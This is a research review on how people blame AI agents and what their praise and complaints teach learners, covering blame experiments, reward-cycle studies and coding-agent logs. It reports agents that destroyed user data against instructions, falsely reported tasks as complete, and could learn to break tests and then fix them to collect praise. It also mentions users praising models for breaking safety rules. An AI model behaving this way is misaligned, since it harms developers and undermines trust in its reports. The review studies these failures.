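*We're more likely to blame AI for moral misdeeds*, Scimex's summary of a study by Joo, reports that people tended to blame an AI system more for wrongdoing when they perceived it as having a more human-like mind. When Joo asked them to distribute blame, they also tended to assign less to the company behind such a system. The company's smaller share does not prove that people thought its conduct was any better.

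Nyilasy and colleagues regard an even split as the correct answer, because the text gave no reason to blame either member. That is debatable, since an employee who can overrule an AI system has an obligation and a capacity to prevent mistakes, and both matter in the theory of Malle and colleagues. The text described the same tasks for both kinds of partner, but participants may have assumed that a real bank would expect its employee to check the machine. If so, their answers might be reasonable guesses about a situation the text described only briefly.

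In the first experiment, people's own share of the blame also varied more with an AI partner (a standard deviation of 33.2 points) than with a human one (23.6 points). A coding agent with a single user learns from that person, who may take much more or much less blame than average.

The experiments differ greatly from feedback at work. They all used imagined bank scenarios, and they measured how participants assigned responsibility, not what they would say to an AI system. None of the experiments was preregistered.

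### Can both findings be true?

Self-serving bias is about whether people treat themselves more kindly than their partner, whereas Nyilasy and colleagues asked whether people treat an AI partner more kindly than a human one. Their first experiment found both effects. Participants put 59.2 points of responsibility on a human colleague and 52.2 on an AI system, more than half in each case. In the third and fourth experiments, participants gave a human colleague slightly more than half and an AI system slightly less than half.

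Imagined stakes may explain some of the remaining conflict, since accepting responsibility for a loan that nobody made has no consequences. *Whose Job Is It Anyway?* (Hinds, Roberts and Jones, 2004) used a real task, in which 292 students each spent about 20 minutes collecting parts with a partner. The partner was a man, a human-like robot or a machine-like robot. The same man secretly operated both robots and followed the same script throughout. The task included some deliberate problems, such as a drawer with too few parts and a moment when the partner misunderstood an instruction. Afterwards, every pair received the same scores for four bins of parts, ranging from 72% to 100%.

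Students blamed human and robot partners almost equally, at 3.27 and 3.34 on a seven-point scale, a difference of about a twentieth of a standard deviation. An effect as large as most of those in the bank experiments would probably have shown up in a sample of this size. However, the students rated their partner's blame separately instead of dividing a fixed total, and a robot on wheels in 2004 may not have seemed much like a modern AI system. The students also had little to lose from a poor score.

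The robot's assigned role mattered more than whether the partner was a robot. Students who read that the robot was their supervisor gave it a blame rating of 3.83, compared with 3.07 for a robot peer and 3.13 for a robot subordinate. They also gave the robot supervisor less credit. Hinds and colleagues suggest that people may resent a supervisor who shows no special skill. An agent that learns from blame could therefore be punished more for the same behaviour if it has a higher-ranking title.

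The experiment also suggests that people who feel more responsible don't necessarily blame their partner much less. Students felt more responsible for the task when they worked with the machine-like robot than with the human-like one (5.02 against 4.64), but they blamed the two robots about equally. Across all the students, those who felt more responsible blamed their partner only slightly less (a correlation of −0.15). Even if the people in the bank experiments would feel more responsible in a real team, they might reprimand the AI system about as much as they did in the experiments.

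*Do We Blame it on the Machine?* (Jia, Wu and Sundar, 2022), a smaller study that also used a real activity, sent 31 students on a treasure hunt with a phone app introduced as an intelligent teammate. The researchers then told each student, at random, that they had come first or 68th out of 74. Winning or losing had no significant overall effect on how students explained the outcome. Less sociable students felt more in control after winning than after losing, as self-serving bias would predict. But they also tended to see the app's actions as less deliberate after losing, which is the opposite of scapegoating. The study is weak evidence either way because it measured each kind of explanation with only one question, and neither question mentioned blame.

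The kind of failure might matter as well. People may hold a human responsible for discrimination because they think machines can't be moral offenders, but readily blame a machine for playing badly. The second bank experiment is evidence against this explanation, because a clerical error (wrong file numbers) that made another team work some overtime produced nearly as large an effect as falsified records. But losing a game usually harms nobody outside the team, so the experiment doesn't rule the explanation out.

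Autonomy is the most promising explanation because it fits several of the results. People blamed robots more when the robots were autonomous, held the human more responsible when they saw the AI system as constrained, and treated humans and machines alike when both acted autonomously. If this is right, a developer will tend to blame herself for a failure if she approved every action, and to blame the agent if she let it run unattended. The agent could then get different feedback for the same mistake. A direct test would need teams that do the same real task, lose real money when they fail, and differ only in how much freedom the agent has.

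### A standard for comparison

To say that people blame an agent too much or too little, researchers need some idea of how much blame it deserves. Chockler and Halpern (2004), in *Responsibility and Blame*, offer a definition of blame that starts from causation. In simple cases, an act causes an outcome if the outcome would not have happened without it. This test fails when there are more causes than the outcome needed. If a candidate wins an election 11–0, no single vote made the difference, but it would be odd to say that no vote helped cause the victory.

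Their solution is to ask how much else would have to change before the act became decisive. If *k* is the smallest number of other changes needed, the degree of responsibility is

responsibility = 1 / (*k* + 1)

In a 6–5 vote, each vote for the winner is decisive, so *k* = 0 and each of those voters has responsibility 1. In an 11–0 vote, five other people would have to switch sides before one voter could change the result, so *k* = 5 and each voter has responsibility 1/6. An act that did not cause the outcome has responsibility 0.

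Now suppose a developer and an agent each prepare half of a release, and an error in either half will crash the app. If only the agent makes an error, its responsibility is 1 and the developer's is 0. If both make errors, correcting the agent's half prevents the crash only if the developer's half is also corrected. That is one other change, so *k* = 1 and each has responsibility 1/2. A developer who put all the blame on the agent would be giving it twice its share.

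The result changes if the developer's job is to review the agent's work. Suppose the app crashes only if the agent writes a faulty line and she misses it. Either of them alone could have prevented the crash, so each has a responsibility of 1. This may be the right answer for many teams where a person supervises an AI system, but a slider that divides 100 points between two parties cannot express it.

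Responsibility depends on what happened, but agents act before they know what will happen. Chockler and Halpern therefore define blame as the degree of responsibility an agent should expect to have for an outcome, given what it knew when it acted. They illustrate this with a firing squad of ten marksmen, only one of whom has live bullets, and none of them knows which one. The marksman with live bullets has responsibility 1 for the prisoner's death and the others have 0, but each has blame 1/10.

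Return to the release in which either error is enough to crash the app. The agent makes an error in its half before the developer has done hers, and it estimates that she will make an error with probability 0.2. In the 80% of cases where she gets her half right, the agent's responsibility would be 1, and in the other 20% it would be 1/2:

blame = 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9

If she then makes an error, the agent's responsibility is 0.5, but its blame is still 0.9. Blame is the better basis for training here because the agent can only choose its actions using what it knows at the time. Chockler and Halpern add that what an agent should have known may matter more than what it did know. For example, ignorance of a side effect that any doctor should know does not excuse a doctor who gives a patient a fatal drug.

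However, under this standard, the agent's blame would fall to 0.75 if it expected the developer to make an error half the time, even though a careless partner seems like a reason to take more care. The definition deliberately leaves out intentions and alternative actions, and it also omits obligation, which is central to the theory of Malle and colleagues. Halpern (2014), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, reviews a refinement of the underlying definition of causality that accounts for how normal or typical events are, because this affects what people regard as a cause. Even so, the numbers are best used to check how blame follows from causes and knowledge, and a person whose judgment differs from them may have a good reason.

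### Dividing blame over a series of decisions

A coding agent may take dozens of steps during a session, with the developer intervening along the way. *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (2021) considers teams like this, in which the result depends on every member's policy. It starts from how much better the team would have done if a group of its members, *S*, had followed the best policy available to them while the others behaved as before. This possible improvement is written Δ(*S*).

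One way to divide blame is the Shapley value, a rule from the theory of cooperative games. For each agent *i*, it considers every group *S* of the other agents and asks how much more the team would gain if *i* improved along with them. It then takes a weighted average:

blame of *i* = sum over all *S* of *w*(*S*) × [Δ(*S* and *i*) − Δ(*S*)]

With *n* agents in the team and |*S*| agents in the group, the weight *w*(*S*) is |*S*|! × (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*!, where *n*! means *n* × (*n* − 1) × … × 1. For a team of two, both weights are 1/2. Suppose a working release is worth 1 point and each partner has made an error that crashes it. The agent's improvement would gain the team nothing if the developer had not improved, and 1 point if the developer had. The agent's blame is therefore 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, the same as its degree of responsibility.

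The Shapley value is the only rule with three attractive properties. The shares add up to the whole loss (efficiency), agents who contribute equally get equal blame (symmetry), and an agent whose contributions to the loss are larger never gets less blame (contribution monotonicity). But it lacks two others. One is rationality, which means that no group should get more blame than the improvement it could have made by itself. In the example, neither partner could have saved the release alone, yet each gets half of the blame. A rule with this property would have to give both of them zero, so neither would learn from the failure.

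The other missing property is performance monotonicity, which means that an agent should not get more blame for doing better. Suppose an agent can write an ambitious change, worth 10 points if the developer reviews it and nothing if she doesn't, or a simple change worth 2 points either way. The developer never reviews anything. If the agent writes the ambitious change, the team scores 0, and the Shapley value gives the agent 1 point of blame and the developer 9. If it writes the simple change, the team scores 2, and each gets 4 points of blame. An agent trained to keep its blame low would therefore choose the ambitious change, even though the team scores less.

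The Banzhaf index uses the same formula but gives every group the same weight, 1/2^(*n* − 1). With two agents, it is identical to the Shapley value. With more, it also generally violates efficiency. Suppose three agents have each made an error and any one error is enough to lose a point. Each agent's share of the blame is a third of the loss under the Shapley value but only a quarter under the Banzhaf index, which leaves a quarter of the loss unassigned. If correcting any two of the three errors would have been enough for the team to succeed, each agent's Banzhaf share would be half the loss, for a total of one and a half times the loss.

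Teammates don't do these calculations before complaining. They would need to know how the team would have fared under different policies, which is feasible in a simulated game but rarely in an office. The rules are most useful in experiments, where researchers could compare the blame people express with the blame a chosen rule assigns. The researchers would still have to defend their choice of rule, since the same blame can be excessive under one rule and fair under another.

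### What misplaced blame teaches an agent

Blaming an agent too much can teach it to stop taking a sound action. Suppose a developer gives an agent 1 point whenever a release it publishes works and takes away 5 points whenever she blames it fully for a crash. One release in five crashes, always because of a library update she chose. If she recognises this and takes away no points, publishing earns an average of 0.8 points per release. If she blames the agent, publishing earns an average of 0.8 − 0.2 × 5 = −0.2 points, so an agent that maximises its score would do better to stop.

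Blaming the agent too little can leave a fault in place. Suppose instead that the crashes happen because the agent routinely runs a quick but inadequate test. A thorough test would prevent them, but it takes longer, and the developer's complaints about the delay lower the agent's reward by 0.3 points per release. If she blames the agent for the crashes, it gets −0.2 points for the quick test and 0.7 for the thorough one, so it has a good reason to switch. If she blames herself, the agent gets 0.8 points for the quick test, which is more than it would get for the thorough one, so it will keep using the quick test.

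How far blame must shift to do damage depends on the agent's alternatives. In the first case, the agent would stop publishing only if the developer assigned it more than 80% of the blame. In the second, it would switch to the thorough test if she assigned it more than 10%. A shift of 7 to 13 points, like the one in the bank experiments, would change the agent's behaviour only if her judgement were close to one of these limits. Complete scapegoating and complete silence are therefore more dangerous than a modest bias in either direction.

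The two errors also differ in how easily an agent can recover from them. An agent that keeps using an inadequate test will keep causing crashes, and each crash gives the developer another chance to find the fault. An agent that has stopped publishing gets no more feedback about publishing, so it may never find out that the action was sound. An agent could correct for a user's habit of deflecting blame only if it had other evidence about the cause, such as a crash report that traced the fault to the library.

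## What do people mean when they reward or punish a learner?

The agents in these last examples added up the developer's points and chose whatever earned the most, but she may not have meant her feedback that way. When she types "Good, the tests pass now", she could be giving the agent a reward and expecting it to seek more, or she could be telling it that it is on the right track. Experiments with simple learners mostly support the second reading, and an agent that assumes the first can learn to do something nobody wanted.

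### Incentives and messages

*People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (Ho, Cushman and colleagues, 2019) compares two hypotheses. Under the reinforcement hypothesis, a reward is an incentive. Parents who give a two-year-old candy for using the toilet expect him to conclude that using the toilet is a good way to get candy. Under the communication hypothesis, a reward is a message about which action was right. The parents expect him to conclude from the candy that using the toilet is correct.

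The child may behave identically in both cases, so a task with only one action to learn cannot separate the hypotheses. A task with several steps can. A reward-maximising learner chooses the course of action with the highest total

*f*₀ + γ*f*₁ + γ²*f*₂ + …

Here *f*₀ is the feedback on its next step, *f*₁ the feedback on the step after that, and so on. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much the learner cares about later feedback. A learner that treats feedback as messages tries instead to work out the teacher's target policy, π*, which is the behaviour the teacher wants to see:

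P(π* | feedback) ∝ P(feedback | π*) × P(π*)

A candidate policy becomes more probable if a teacher who wanted the learner to follow it would likely have given the feedback the learner received.

### How praise can reward going in circles

Suppose a dog has to take two steps forward to reach a house, where the task ends. Its owner gives +1 for each step forward and −0.5 for each step back, which seems sensible. With a discount factor of 0.9, walking straight to the house is worth

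1 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.9

The dog could also step forward and back forever. Each round trip earns 1 − 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55, and is worth 0.81 times as much as the one before, so the total is

(1 − 0.45) / (1 − 0.81) ≈ 2.9

A dog that wants as much reward as possible should therefore never enter the house. Its owner has created a positive reward cycle, a loop of actions that earns net praise each time the dog repeats it. She could make the direct route better by taking away more than about 0.71 for a step back, by giving more than about 2.1 for the final step, or by giving nothing for the first step. A less patient dog would also go in, because the direct route is worth more when the discount factor is below about 0.82.

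A dog that treated the same feedback as messages about which actions are right would go into the house, however much praise it could collect outside. In the version that Ho and colleagues programmed, feedback of *f* multiplies the odds that an action was right by e^(2*f*). If the dog starts out undecided between stepping forward and stepping back from the middle tile, a +1 for stepping forward raises the odds in favour of forward to about 7 to 1, and a −0.5 for stepping back then raises them to about 20 to 1.

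A coding agent could go wrong in the same way as the first dog. If a developer thanks it whenever a failing test passes and complains only mildly when a test breaks, an agent that maximises thanks could collect more of them by breaking tests and then fixing them.

### Training a virtual dog

People who think of rewards as incentives would be expected to avoid positive reward cycles, or remove them once a learner starts to exploit them, while people who think of rewards as messages have no reason to. Ho, Littman and colleagues (2015) tested this in *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments*, using a virtual dog on a grid of nine tiles. The dog had to walk four steps, up and then across, to a house in the opposite corner, without entering the four garden tiles. Participants responded to each step with a slider that ran from a mild electric shock (−1) through scolding, doing nothing and praise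 to a few treats (+1).

In the first experiment, 39 people each watched 24 different dogs take one step each, covering every possible move. The researchers added up each person's feedback for the steps of a six-step loop, which follows the path for three steps and returns to the start through the garden. The total averaged +1.20, and 36 of the 39 people gave the loop a net reward. Thirty-five of them said that a dog would prefer two scoldings and four praises to nothing, so they were not assuming that dogs mind scolding much more than they enjoy praise.

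Even if one loop earns a net reward, a learner might not choose it, because going into the house may be worth more. In the 2019 paper, which reanalyses these data, Ho and colleagues therefore calculated what a reward-maximising dog would do under each person's feedback. With a discount factor of 0.99, feedback from 38 of the 39 people would have led the dog to go in circles.

Only 15 people closely matched the communication hypothesis, rewarding right moves and punishing wrong ones. Another 16 rewarded any step along the path, even one away from the house, which neither hypothesis had predicted. Ho and colleagues suggest that these people may have wanted to teach the dog to stay on the path before teaching it where to go. If so, their rewards were still messages, but about the dog's location, not its direction. A learner that treated them as feedback on its direction would misinterpret them.

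The mixture of physical and verbal feedback on the slider might have confused people, so Ho and colleagues repeated the experiment with 80 others. Half could use only physical feedback, ranging from a shock to a biscuit, and half could use only words. In the physical group, 36 of 40 people produced at least one positive reward cycle, as did 35 of 40 in the verbal group.

Teaching one dog over time reduced the problem but did not remove it. In the second experiment, 37 people trained a single dog for eight simulated days, expecting a bonus that depended on how well it would later do alone. The dog actually followed a script, improving until it was perfect on days six and seven, then walking the six-step loop on day eight. The loop still earned a net reward from 24 of them, and the average was +0.67. When Ho and colleagues gave 41 new participants a dog that was perfect for seven days before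 it walked the loop, the average was +0.19, which they could not distinguish from zero. These participants still rewarded the individual correct steps, but less than the previous group had.

The fading rewards are the best evidence in these experiments for the reinforcement hypothesis, since a teacher who uses rewards as incentives should wean the learner off rewards for intermediate steps. But a teacher who uses rewards to communicate also has less to communicate once the dog knows the way. The teacher may also come to expect more of the dog and praise it less for the same step, which would be policy-dependent feedback.

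### Teaching a learner that exploits praise

A scripted dog can't take advantage of its teacher's mistakes, so Ho and colleagues ran three further experiments, with 180 people each, in which participants trained programs that learned from their feedback over ten simulated days. Four of the six programs maximised reward, and two treated feedback as messages. The learner appeared as a dog in two of the experiments and, in the third, as a four-year-old boy who had to reach the bathroom without tracking mud onto a white carpet.

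People taught every kind of learner to stay on the path. They could also get learners to finish the task if those learners treated feedback as messages, but the reward-maximising learners tended to wander back and forth collecting praise. Their teachers saw this but did not cut the rewards for intermediate steps any more than other teachers did. In the first of the three experiments, the reward-maximising learners that planned ahead were the hardest to teach, yet people rewarded them more than those that learned by trial and error.

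In simulations, an artificial teacher that gave a high reward for reaching the house and punished steps backward or into the garden successfully taught all six learning programs, so the programs were not the problem.

These results are stronger evidence that people's feedback fails as an incentive than that people intend it as a message. Someone could mean to offer incentives but design them badly. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that even people who understand reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that deals with maximising reward, often create positive reward cycles by mistake. The participants' failure to adjust counts against this explanation, but they may have seen that something was wrong without working out what. The difference matters less to someone designing a learner than to a psychologist, because a learner that simply maximised this feedback would go wrong either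 way.

### Why feedback from people is special

In *Social is special*, Ho, MacGlashan and colleagues (2017) argue that people should learn from criticism differently from how they learn from being pricked by a thorn. They distinguish reward, which is how good an experience is in itself, from value, which is how much future reward an action tends to lead to. For example, eating honey is rewarding, and opening the jar has value because it leads to eating the honey. They propose that a learner should treat praise as information about an action's value, given by someone who may already know which actions lead to reward.

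A learner that does this can keep a good habit after the praise stops. In their example, a student whose mentor praises short, clear sentences goes on writing them after he graduates and the mentor stops reading his work. A student who wrote that way only for the praise would eventually give it up. In an experiment they cite, children got stickers or praise for eating a vegetable they disliked. Three months after the rewards ended, they still ate more of it than children who had only been exposed to it. Software that maximises reward is more likely to lose what it has learned, because people often stop giving feedback once a learner succeeds.

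The learner can also draw conclusions about actions that nobody has commented on. For example, a mother scolds her toddler for climbing onto a chair. From the chair, he could reach the kitchen counter and a shiny object that she knows is a butcher's knife. The child can infer that she would also object to him climbing onto the counter or playing with the object. Similarly, a developer who scolds an agent for publishing without permission would expect it to ask before emailing her customers.

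To learn in this way, the child or the agent has to recognise which reactions are meant as messages. Ho and colleagues give the example of classmates who laugh when someone passes gas. The laughter is rarely meant to encourage that person to do it again. Ho and colleagues' evidence that people have the necessary abilities comes mostly from research on imitation and demonstration, because few studies had tested those abilities with rewards and punishments.

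Researchers can test what people mean by punishment by removing the harm and keeping the message. Sarin, Ho and colleagues (2021), in *Punishment is Organized around Principles of Communicative Inference*, found that people expect a harmless punishment that communicates something to work as well as a harmful one. *Punishment*, a shorter account of this research, adds that people sometimes prefer harmless punishments and expect learning to depend on how easily the learner can work out what the punishment means. These findings are about what people expect, not how much anyone learned. If people have the same expectations of software, a developer may think a mild complaint is enough, so the agent should not infer from its mildness that the mistake was unimportant.

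A learner's conclusions also depend on its beliefs about the person punishing it. In *What people learn from punishment*, participants read about punishments in unfamiliar societies and judged how wrong the act was and what motivated the authority. Their initial beliefs about the authority and the act influenced how far they changed their minds, according to MIT's *Learning from punishment*. An agent that reasons this way could discount an unfair reprimand, but it could also dismiss a fair one if it wrongly believed the user was biased against it.

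The learner may not be the only audience for a punishment. *Modeling punishment as a rational communicative social action* argues that people choose punishments partly based on how observers will judge them. For example, a developer might blame the agent where her manager will read it.

### Guidance and encouragement

People also use rewards to suggest what a learner should do next. In *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal (2006) had 18 people teach a reward-maximising virtual robot called Sophie to bake a cake. Participants could send a positive or negative reward at any time, and could click on an object to show what the reward was about. The instructions described these rewards as feedback, but 15 of the 18 rewarded an empty bowl or tray that was still on the shelf. The robot had not done anything useful with it yet, so the reward made sense only as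 a hint to use it.

The robot could not recognize hints and treated them as rewards for its current situation. In a companion paper, Thomaz and Breazeal (2006) changed the software to accept guidance and found that the robot learned significantly better on several measures.

Sophie's teachers also gave mostly positive rewards (69.8% on average), and most favoured them even in the first quarter of training, before the robot was doing well. Thomaz and colleagues suggest that people may have wanted to encourage it, and several participants said they thought it would learn better from positive feedback. Another possible reason is that the robot did not visibly react to negative rewards, so people may have felt it was ignoring them.

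This positive bias also appears in other studies, sometimes even when the agent performs very poorly. Eggers, Dai and Gombolay (2025) report in *Use of Winsome Robots for Understanding Human Feedback (UWU)* that 17% of participants in work by Knox and Stone kept giving positive feedback to an agent playing the video game Tetris terribly. In their own pilot study, Eggers and colleagues showed 14 people recordings of a robot arm moving a soft toy. Half the recordings showed clear failures, but people still gave more positive than negative feedback. The average ratio was 2.65 when the robot had a cute face and 1.71 when it had a plain one, a difference that could be due to chance in such a small sample (p = 0.061).

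Encouragement can create a positive reward cycle where there was none. Suppose the dog's owner takes away a point for a step back, so that looping is worth about 0.5 and walking to the house is worth 1.9. She then adds half a point of encouragement to everything the dog does, so a step forward earns 1.5 and a step back earns −0.5. Walking to the house is worth 2.85, but looping is worth (1.5 − 0.45) / (1 − 0.81) ≈ 5.5. She still prefers a step forward to a step back by the same margin, but the dog now earns less by finishing because the encouragement stops when the task ends.

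Knox and Stone call this the "positive circuits" problem, and first described it in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*. Their later paper, *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* (2015), points out that designers had been avoiding it by using low discount factors, which make learners short-sighted. Discount factors are rarely below 0.9 when a program supplies the rewards, but most earlier systems that learned from people used values between 0.7 and 0.9. Sophie's was 0.75, low enough for the dog in the first example to go into the house.

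A learner that treats feedback as messages avoids the loop, but the bias can still mislead it. If it interprets every positive number as "right" and someone praises terrible moves in Tetris, it will learn that those moves are good.

### What a learner should assume

To start with, an agent is safest treating praise and blame as evidence of what a person wants, rather than trying to collect as much praise as possible. It should compare each reaction with that person's usual reactions, because "fine" from someone who normally says "brilliant" may be a criticism. It should also consider that the person may be commenting on what it should do next.

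The evidence for these assumptions is weaker for coding agents than for virtual dogs. Ho and colleagues presented their learners as dogs or a child, never as AI systems, and used the same nine-tile map throughout. Sophie's teachers knew they were training a robot, but teaching was their only task. A developer mainly wants a working release, and may not know or care whether the agent learns from what she types. When she writes "You broke the release", she may just be telling the agent to fix it. She can also explain what she wants in a sentence, which the dog's teachers could not do, so her praise may be more of a courtesy and less informative than theirs.

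Modern agents can also be both kinds of learner at once. A language model can read a complaint as a message and act on it in the same conversation, and the company that makes the model can later turn that complaint into a score and train the model to maximise such scores. An agent might therefore understand that a developer wants her app finished, but still learn to break tests and repair them because she thanks it for the repairs. To find out how likely this is, researchers could give people a capable agent and a shared task with many intermediate steps, then check whether training on their praise would teach the agent to repeat such cycles.

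## How informative are the corrections people give AI agents at work?

Developers often correct coding agents, but they do it to get their software working, whereas the people who trained the virtual dog meant to teach it. Developers' corrections can be specific, but they cover only the failures that developers notice and bother to mention. Programs that search the logs for complaints also often misread them. Language models fix an answer more often when a complaint explains what is wrong with it. It is less certain that training on such complaints makes a model better at other tasks.

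### How often developers push back

Baumann and colleagues measured pushback in the roughly 69% of SWE-chat sessions that used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Developers corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported a failure after about 46% of prompts, and interrupted it on about 4.5%. The agent asked a clarifying question on only about 3%, so developers usually pointed out its wrong guesses after it had done the work.

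The timing of an interruption can be informative. An agent leaves planning mode when it finishes a plan and prepares to carry it out. This step accounted for about 0.1% of all the agents' actions but was the last action in 14.7% of interrupted turns. A developer who stops the agent there is probably objecting to the plan, because the agent has not yet written the code.

These developers are not typical. They work on public projects and chose to install a logging tool from the company Entire, whose own project supplied about 16% of the sessions. Only 589 people contributed. The tool publishes a session only if the developer saves some code from it, so the data may leave out sessions in which a developer gave up and discarded all the code. A language model gave the sessions in the data an average success rating of 73.2 out of 100. If the missing sessions made up 20% of all sessions and each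 scored zero, the average would be 58.6.

The 46% figure is also rough. A small language model, Qwen3.5-9B, classified each message as pushback or not, using the conversation before it as context. On 100 messages that two of the researchers had labelled, the model matched their labels 79% of the time. The researchers had agreed with each other on 94% of the messages before discussing them, so the messages were mostly clear. If the model was wrong about 21% of all messages, always in the same direction, the true rate could be as low as 25% or as high as 67%. Errors in opposite directions partly cancel out, so the real uncertainty is probably smaller.

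Pushback also includes messages that don't blame the agent. The model's instructions defined a change of direction, such as "actually, let's do X instead", as a correction. A developer may write this after the agent has done what she asked, because she saw the result and wanted something else. An agent that treated her message as a punishment would learn to avoid good work.

Tang and colleagues used a stricter definition and found far fewer complaints. They grouped messages about the same problem into one episode and required evidence that the developer had objected to what the agent did. They counted about 5 failures per 100 user messages in command-line sessions, the setting that SWE-chat covers, and 13 per 100 in code-editor sessions. The two studies overlap, since 5,785 of Tang and colleagues' 20,574 sessions came from an earlier release of SWE-chat. Two companies with similar conversations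 could therefore have very different amounts of blame to train on, depending on how they define a complaint.

### What developers complain about

The other 14,789 sessions came from developers who exported their chats with a tool called SpecStory. Tang and colleagues sorted the 16,118 episodes they found into seven main forms. An episode could have more than one label, so the shares add up to more than 100%.

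| What the agent did wrong | Share of episodes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Broke an explicit constraint | 38.3% | Destroyed a login system's user data, then made a change that would have destroyed it again |
| Misread what the developer wanted | 27.0% | Built an endlessly scrolling page for someone who wanted to move from page to page |
| Misreported its own work | 22.6% | Declared ten out of ten tasks complete when one feature still caused a database error |
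| Wrote faulty code | 17.8% | Added a test that expected the wrong year |
| Misdiagnosed a technical problem | 11.6% | Said that the files causing an error did not exist |
| Went beyond the request | 10.2% | Changed the layout of a presentation when asked why one slide was landscape |
| Ran a command incorrectly | 2.9% | Used a command format that the developer's system did not accept |

Many of these complaints contain a usable lesson. The developer who asked how to get to the next page revealed what she had meant by "paginate", and the one with the presentation added that he wanted every slide in landscape. The agent had broken a clear instruction in 36.5% of episodes, where it should follow instructions more closely. An underspecified request contributed to 15.4% of episodes, and in those the agent might do better to ask what the person wants.

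In another 26.9% of episodes, the cause was not clear from the conversation. The share was about half for faulty code and for false reports, where the explanation often lay in files or program states missing from the log. Even the identified causes are uncertain, since two experts independently labelled a sample and agreed on 65% of it, and the language model that labelled the full set matched their final answers 72% of the time.

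The model that searched for complaints made a more serious mistake when it reported complaints that no one had made. It first produced 29,896 records of failures, and a second check kept only 53.9% of them. In about two-fifths of the discarded records, the developer had expressed no dissatisfaction, and the model had mostly applied its own standard for how an agent should behave. The rest described failures that the log could not establish, such as skipped steps that the agent might have carried out outside the recorded chat.

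The second check worked well, and experts judged 93% of a sample of 200 surviving records to be genuine. But a company that trained a product on the unchecked records would have penalized its agent for almost as many unsupported failures as supported ones. The experiments on failed teams showed that people can misplace blame, but these errors came from a program that attributed failures to the agent when no person had blamed it.

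### Failures that nobody mentions

Developers often judge an agent's work by what the agent tells them about it. In one of Tang and colleagues' examples, a developer asked the agent to check item by item whether a task was finished and working. The agent replied that everything was complete, but when the developer tried to add an internet address, he got an error because the database lacked a column. If he had believed the agent and stopped there, the log would have ended in apparent success. The 22.6% figure covers only the false reports that developers caught, so we can't tell from it how many they believed.

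Developers who complain a lot still miss some faults. Baumann and colleagues ran a security scanner on the saved code and found 0.47 new vulnerabilities per 1,000 lines in sessions where the agent wrote nearly all of it, compared with 0.15 where the developer and the agent both wrote code. Developers pushed back at roughly the same rate in both kinds of session. A single rule about build settings produced a third of the scanner's findings, so the count is not a direct measure of danger. Still, an agent that learned only from pushback would have had no sign that its code was less secure when it worked alone. Pushback was much more common in work on user interfaces, where it reached 74%, perhaps because a misplaced button is easy to see.

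A developer may also notice a fault and fix it without telling the agent. Baumann and colleagues found that developers deleted about 30% of agent-written code before saving their work. The researchers could see these deletions because they had the code as well as the conversations, but a chat log doesn't record a deletion that the developer never mentions. Tang and colleagues expect minor coding errors to go unmentioned more often than failures to follow instructions. Faulty code is therefore probably more common, relative to the other failures, than the table suggests.

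Logs seldom show whether a correction worked. Tang and colleagues could see a resolution in only 9.3% of episodes, partly because people are more likely to report a failure than to confirm a success. In 91.5% of the episodes with a visible resolution, the agent fixed the problem after the developer objected, and in only 3% it corrected itself.

In *ThoughtTrace*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) studied what people leave unsaid by asking 1,058 people to write notes that a chatbot could not see while they used it for everyday tasks. Most reactions were favourable, and 72% were plain approval. But there were 1,000 cases of dissatisfaction in the notes and only 450 in the messages, so at least 550 complaints never reached the chatbot.

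Better models would not easily infer the reactions these users kept private. Three leading models tried to do so from the conversation, including the user's next message where there was one. On a scale from 1 to 5, their guesses averaged 2.54 for similarity to the real reactions. The participants were paid volunteers with ten minutes per task, so they had less reason to speak up than a developer who has to keep using a broken app. Having to write down their reactions may also have made them more critical than usual.

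### Is the feedback too noisy to learn from?

Coding agents seem to retain little from one correction to the next. Tang and colleagues found that after a session with at least one failure, the next session in the same project also had a failure 51.9% of the time, compared with 33.6% after a session without any. Some projects are harder than others, which could produce the same pattern. But agents also tended to repeat the same kind of failure, so there is plenty that training on past corrections might improve.

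Liu and colleagues are sceptical that training on this kind of feedback works well. They studied chatbot logs from LMSYS, where people compared anonymous models, and WildChat, where people used GPT models for free in return for sharing their conversations. They labelled 109 conversations by hand and found that complaints were common in the later turns, while praise was rare.

In LMSYS, many of the requests that led to praise were attempts to get the model to break its safety rules, and users praised it for doing so. An agent trained to earn praise would learn to comply with harmful requests. In WildChat, by contrast, the requests that led to praise were better written on average than the others, so some users were probably praising a good answer to a demanding question.

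Liu and colleagues then tested whether complaints could improve a model. They had GPT-4o-mini rewrite answers that had drawn complaints, in one version using the complaint and in the other using only the original request. They trained two small models, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, on 20,000 rewrites of each kind from each collection, which gave four comparisons.

On MT-Bench, a test of 80 fairly simple two-part questions, the rewrites based on complaints led to higher scores in three comparisons and made almost no difference in the fourth. On WildBench, which uses longer and harder requests from real users, they led to lower scores in all four. The largest difference was for Mistral-7B trained on WildChat, which scored 31.8 with the complaints and 51.7 without them. Liu and colleagues suggest that a model trained to guess unstated wishes may follow clear instructions less closely. That would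 be a problem for a coding agent, since developers already complain most about agents not following instructions.

Liu and colleagues trained Vicuna-7B to favour answers that users had praised in LMSYS and avoid those they had criticised, without using the content of the feedback. The model's MT-Bench score stayed the same, and its WildBench score fell from 26.0 to 21.3.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues reply that the feedback is useful but automatic judges fail to detect the improvement. In their tests on real conversations, a large model and a small one both resolved more complaints when given the feedback. For a more controlled test, they took 500 answers from a strong model and had another model damage each one in four ways, for example by removing a condition from a database command so that it would erase every user instead of only the inactive ones. Simulated users then pointed out the errors.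 With this feedback, the large model repaired 95.6% of the answers, compared with 86.3% without it. The small model repaired 80.8%, compared with 49.2%.

An AI judge should always have preferred the repaired answer when the large model had fixed the planted error only with feedback, but it did so in just 55% of these cases. On real conversations, the figure was 34%. Don-Yehiya and colleagues found that revisions made without feedback contained more changes of style, which the judge tended to reward. The large model also recognised only 72% of repairs to errors it could not fix without help, compared with 88% of repairs to errors it could fix by itself.

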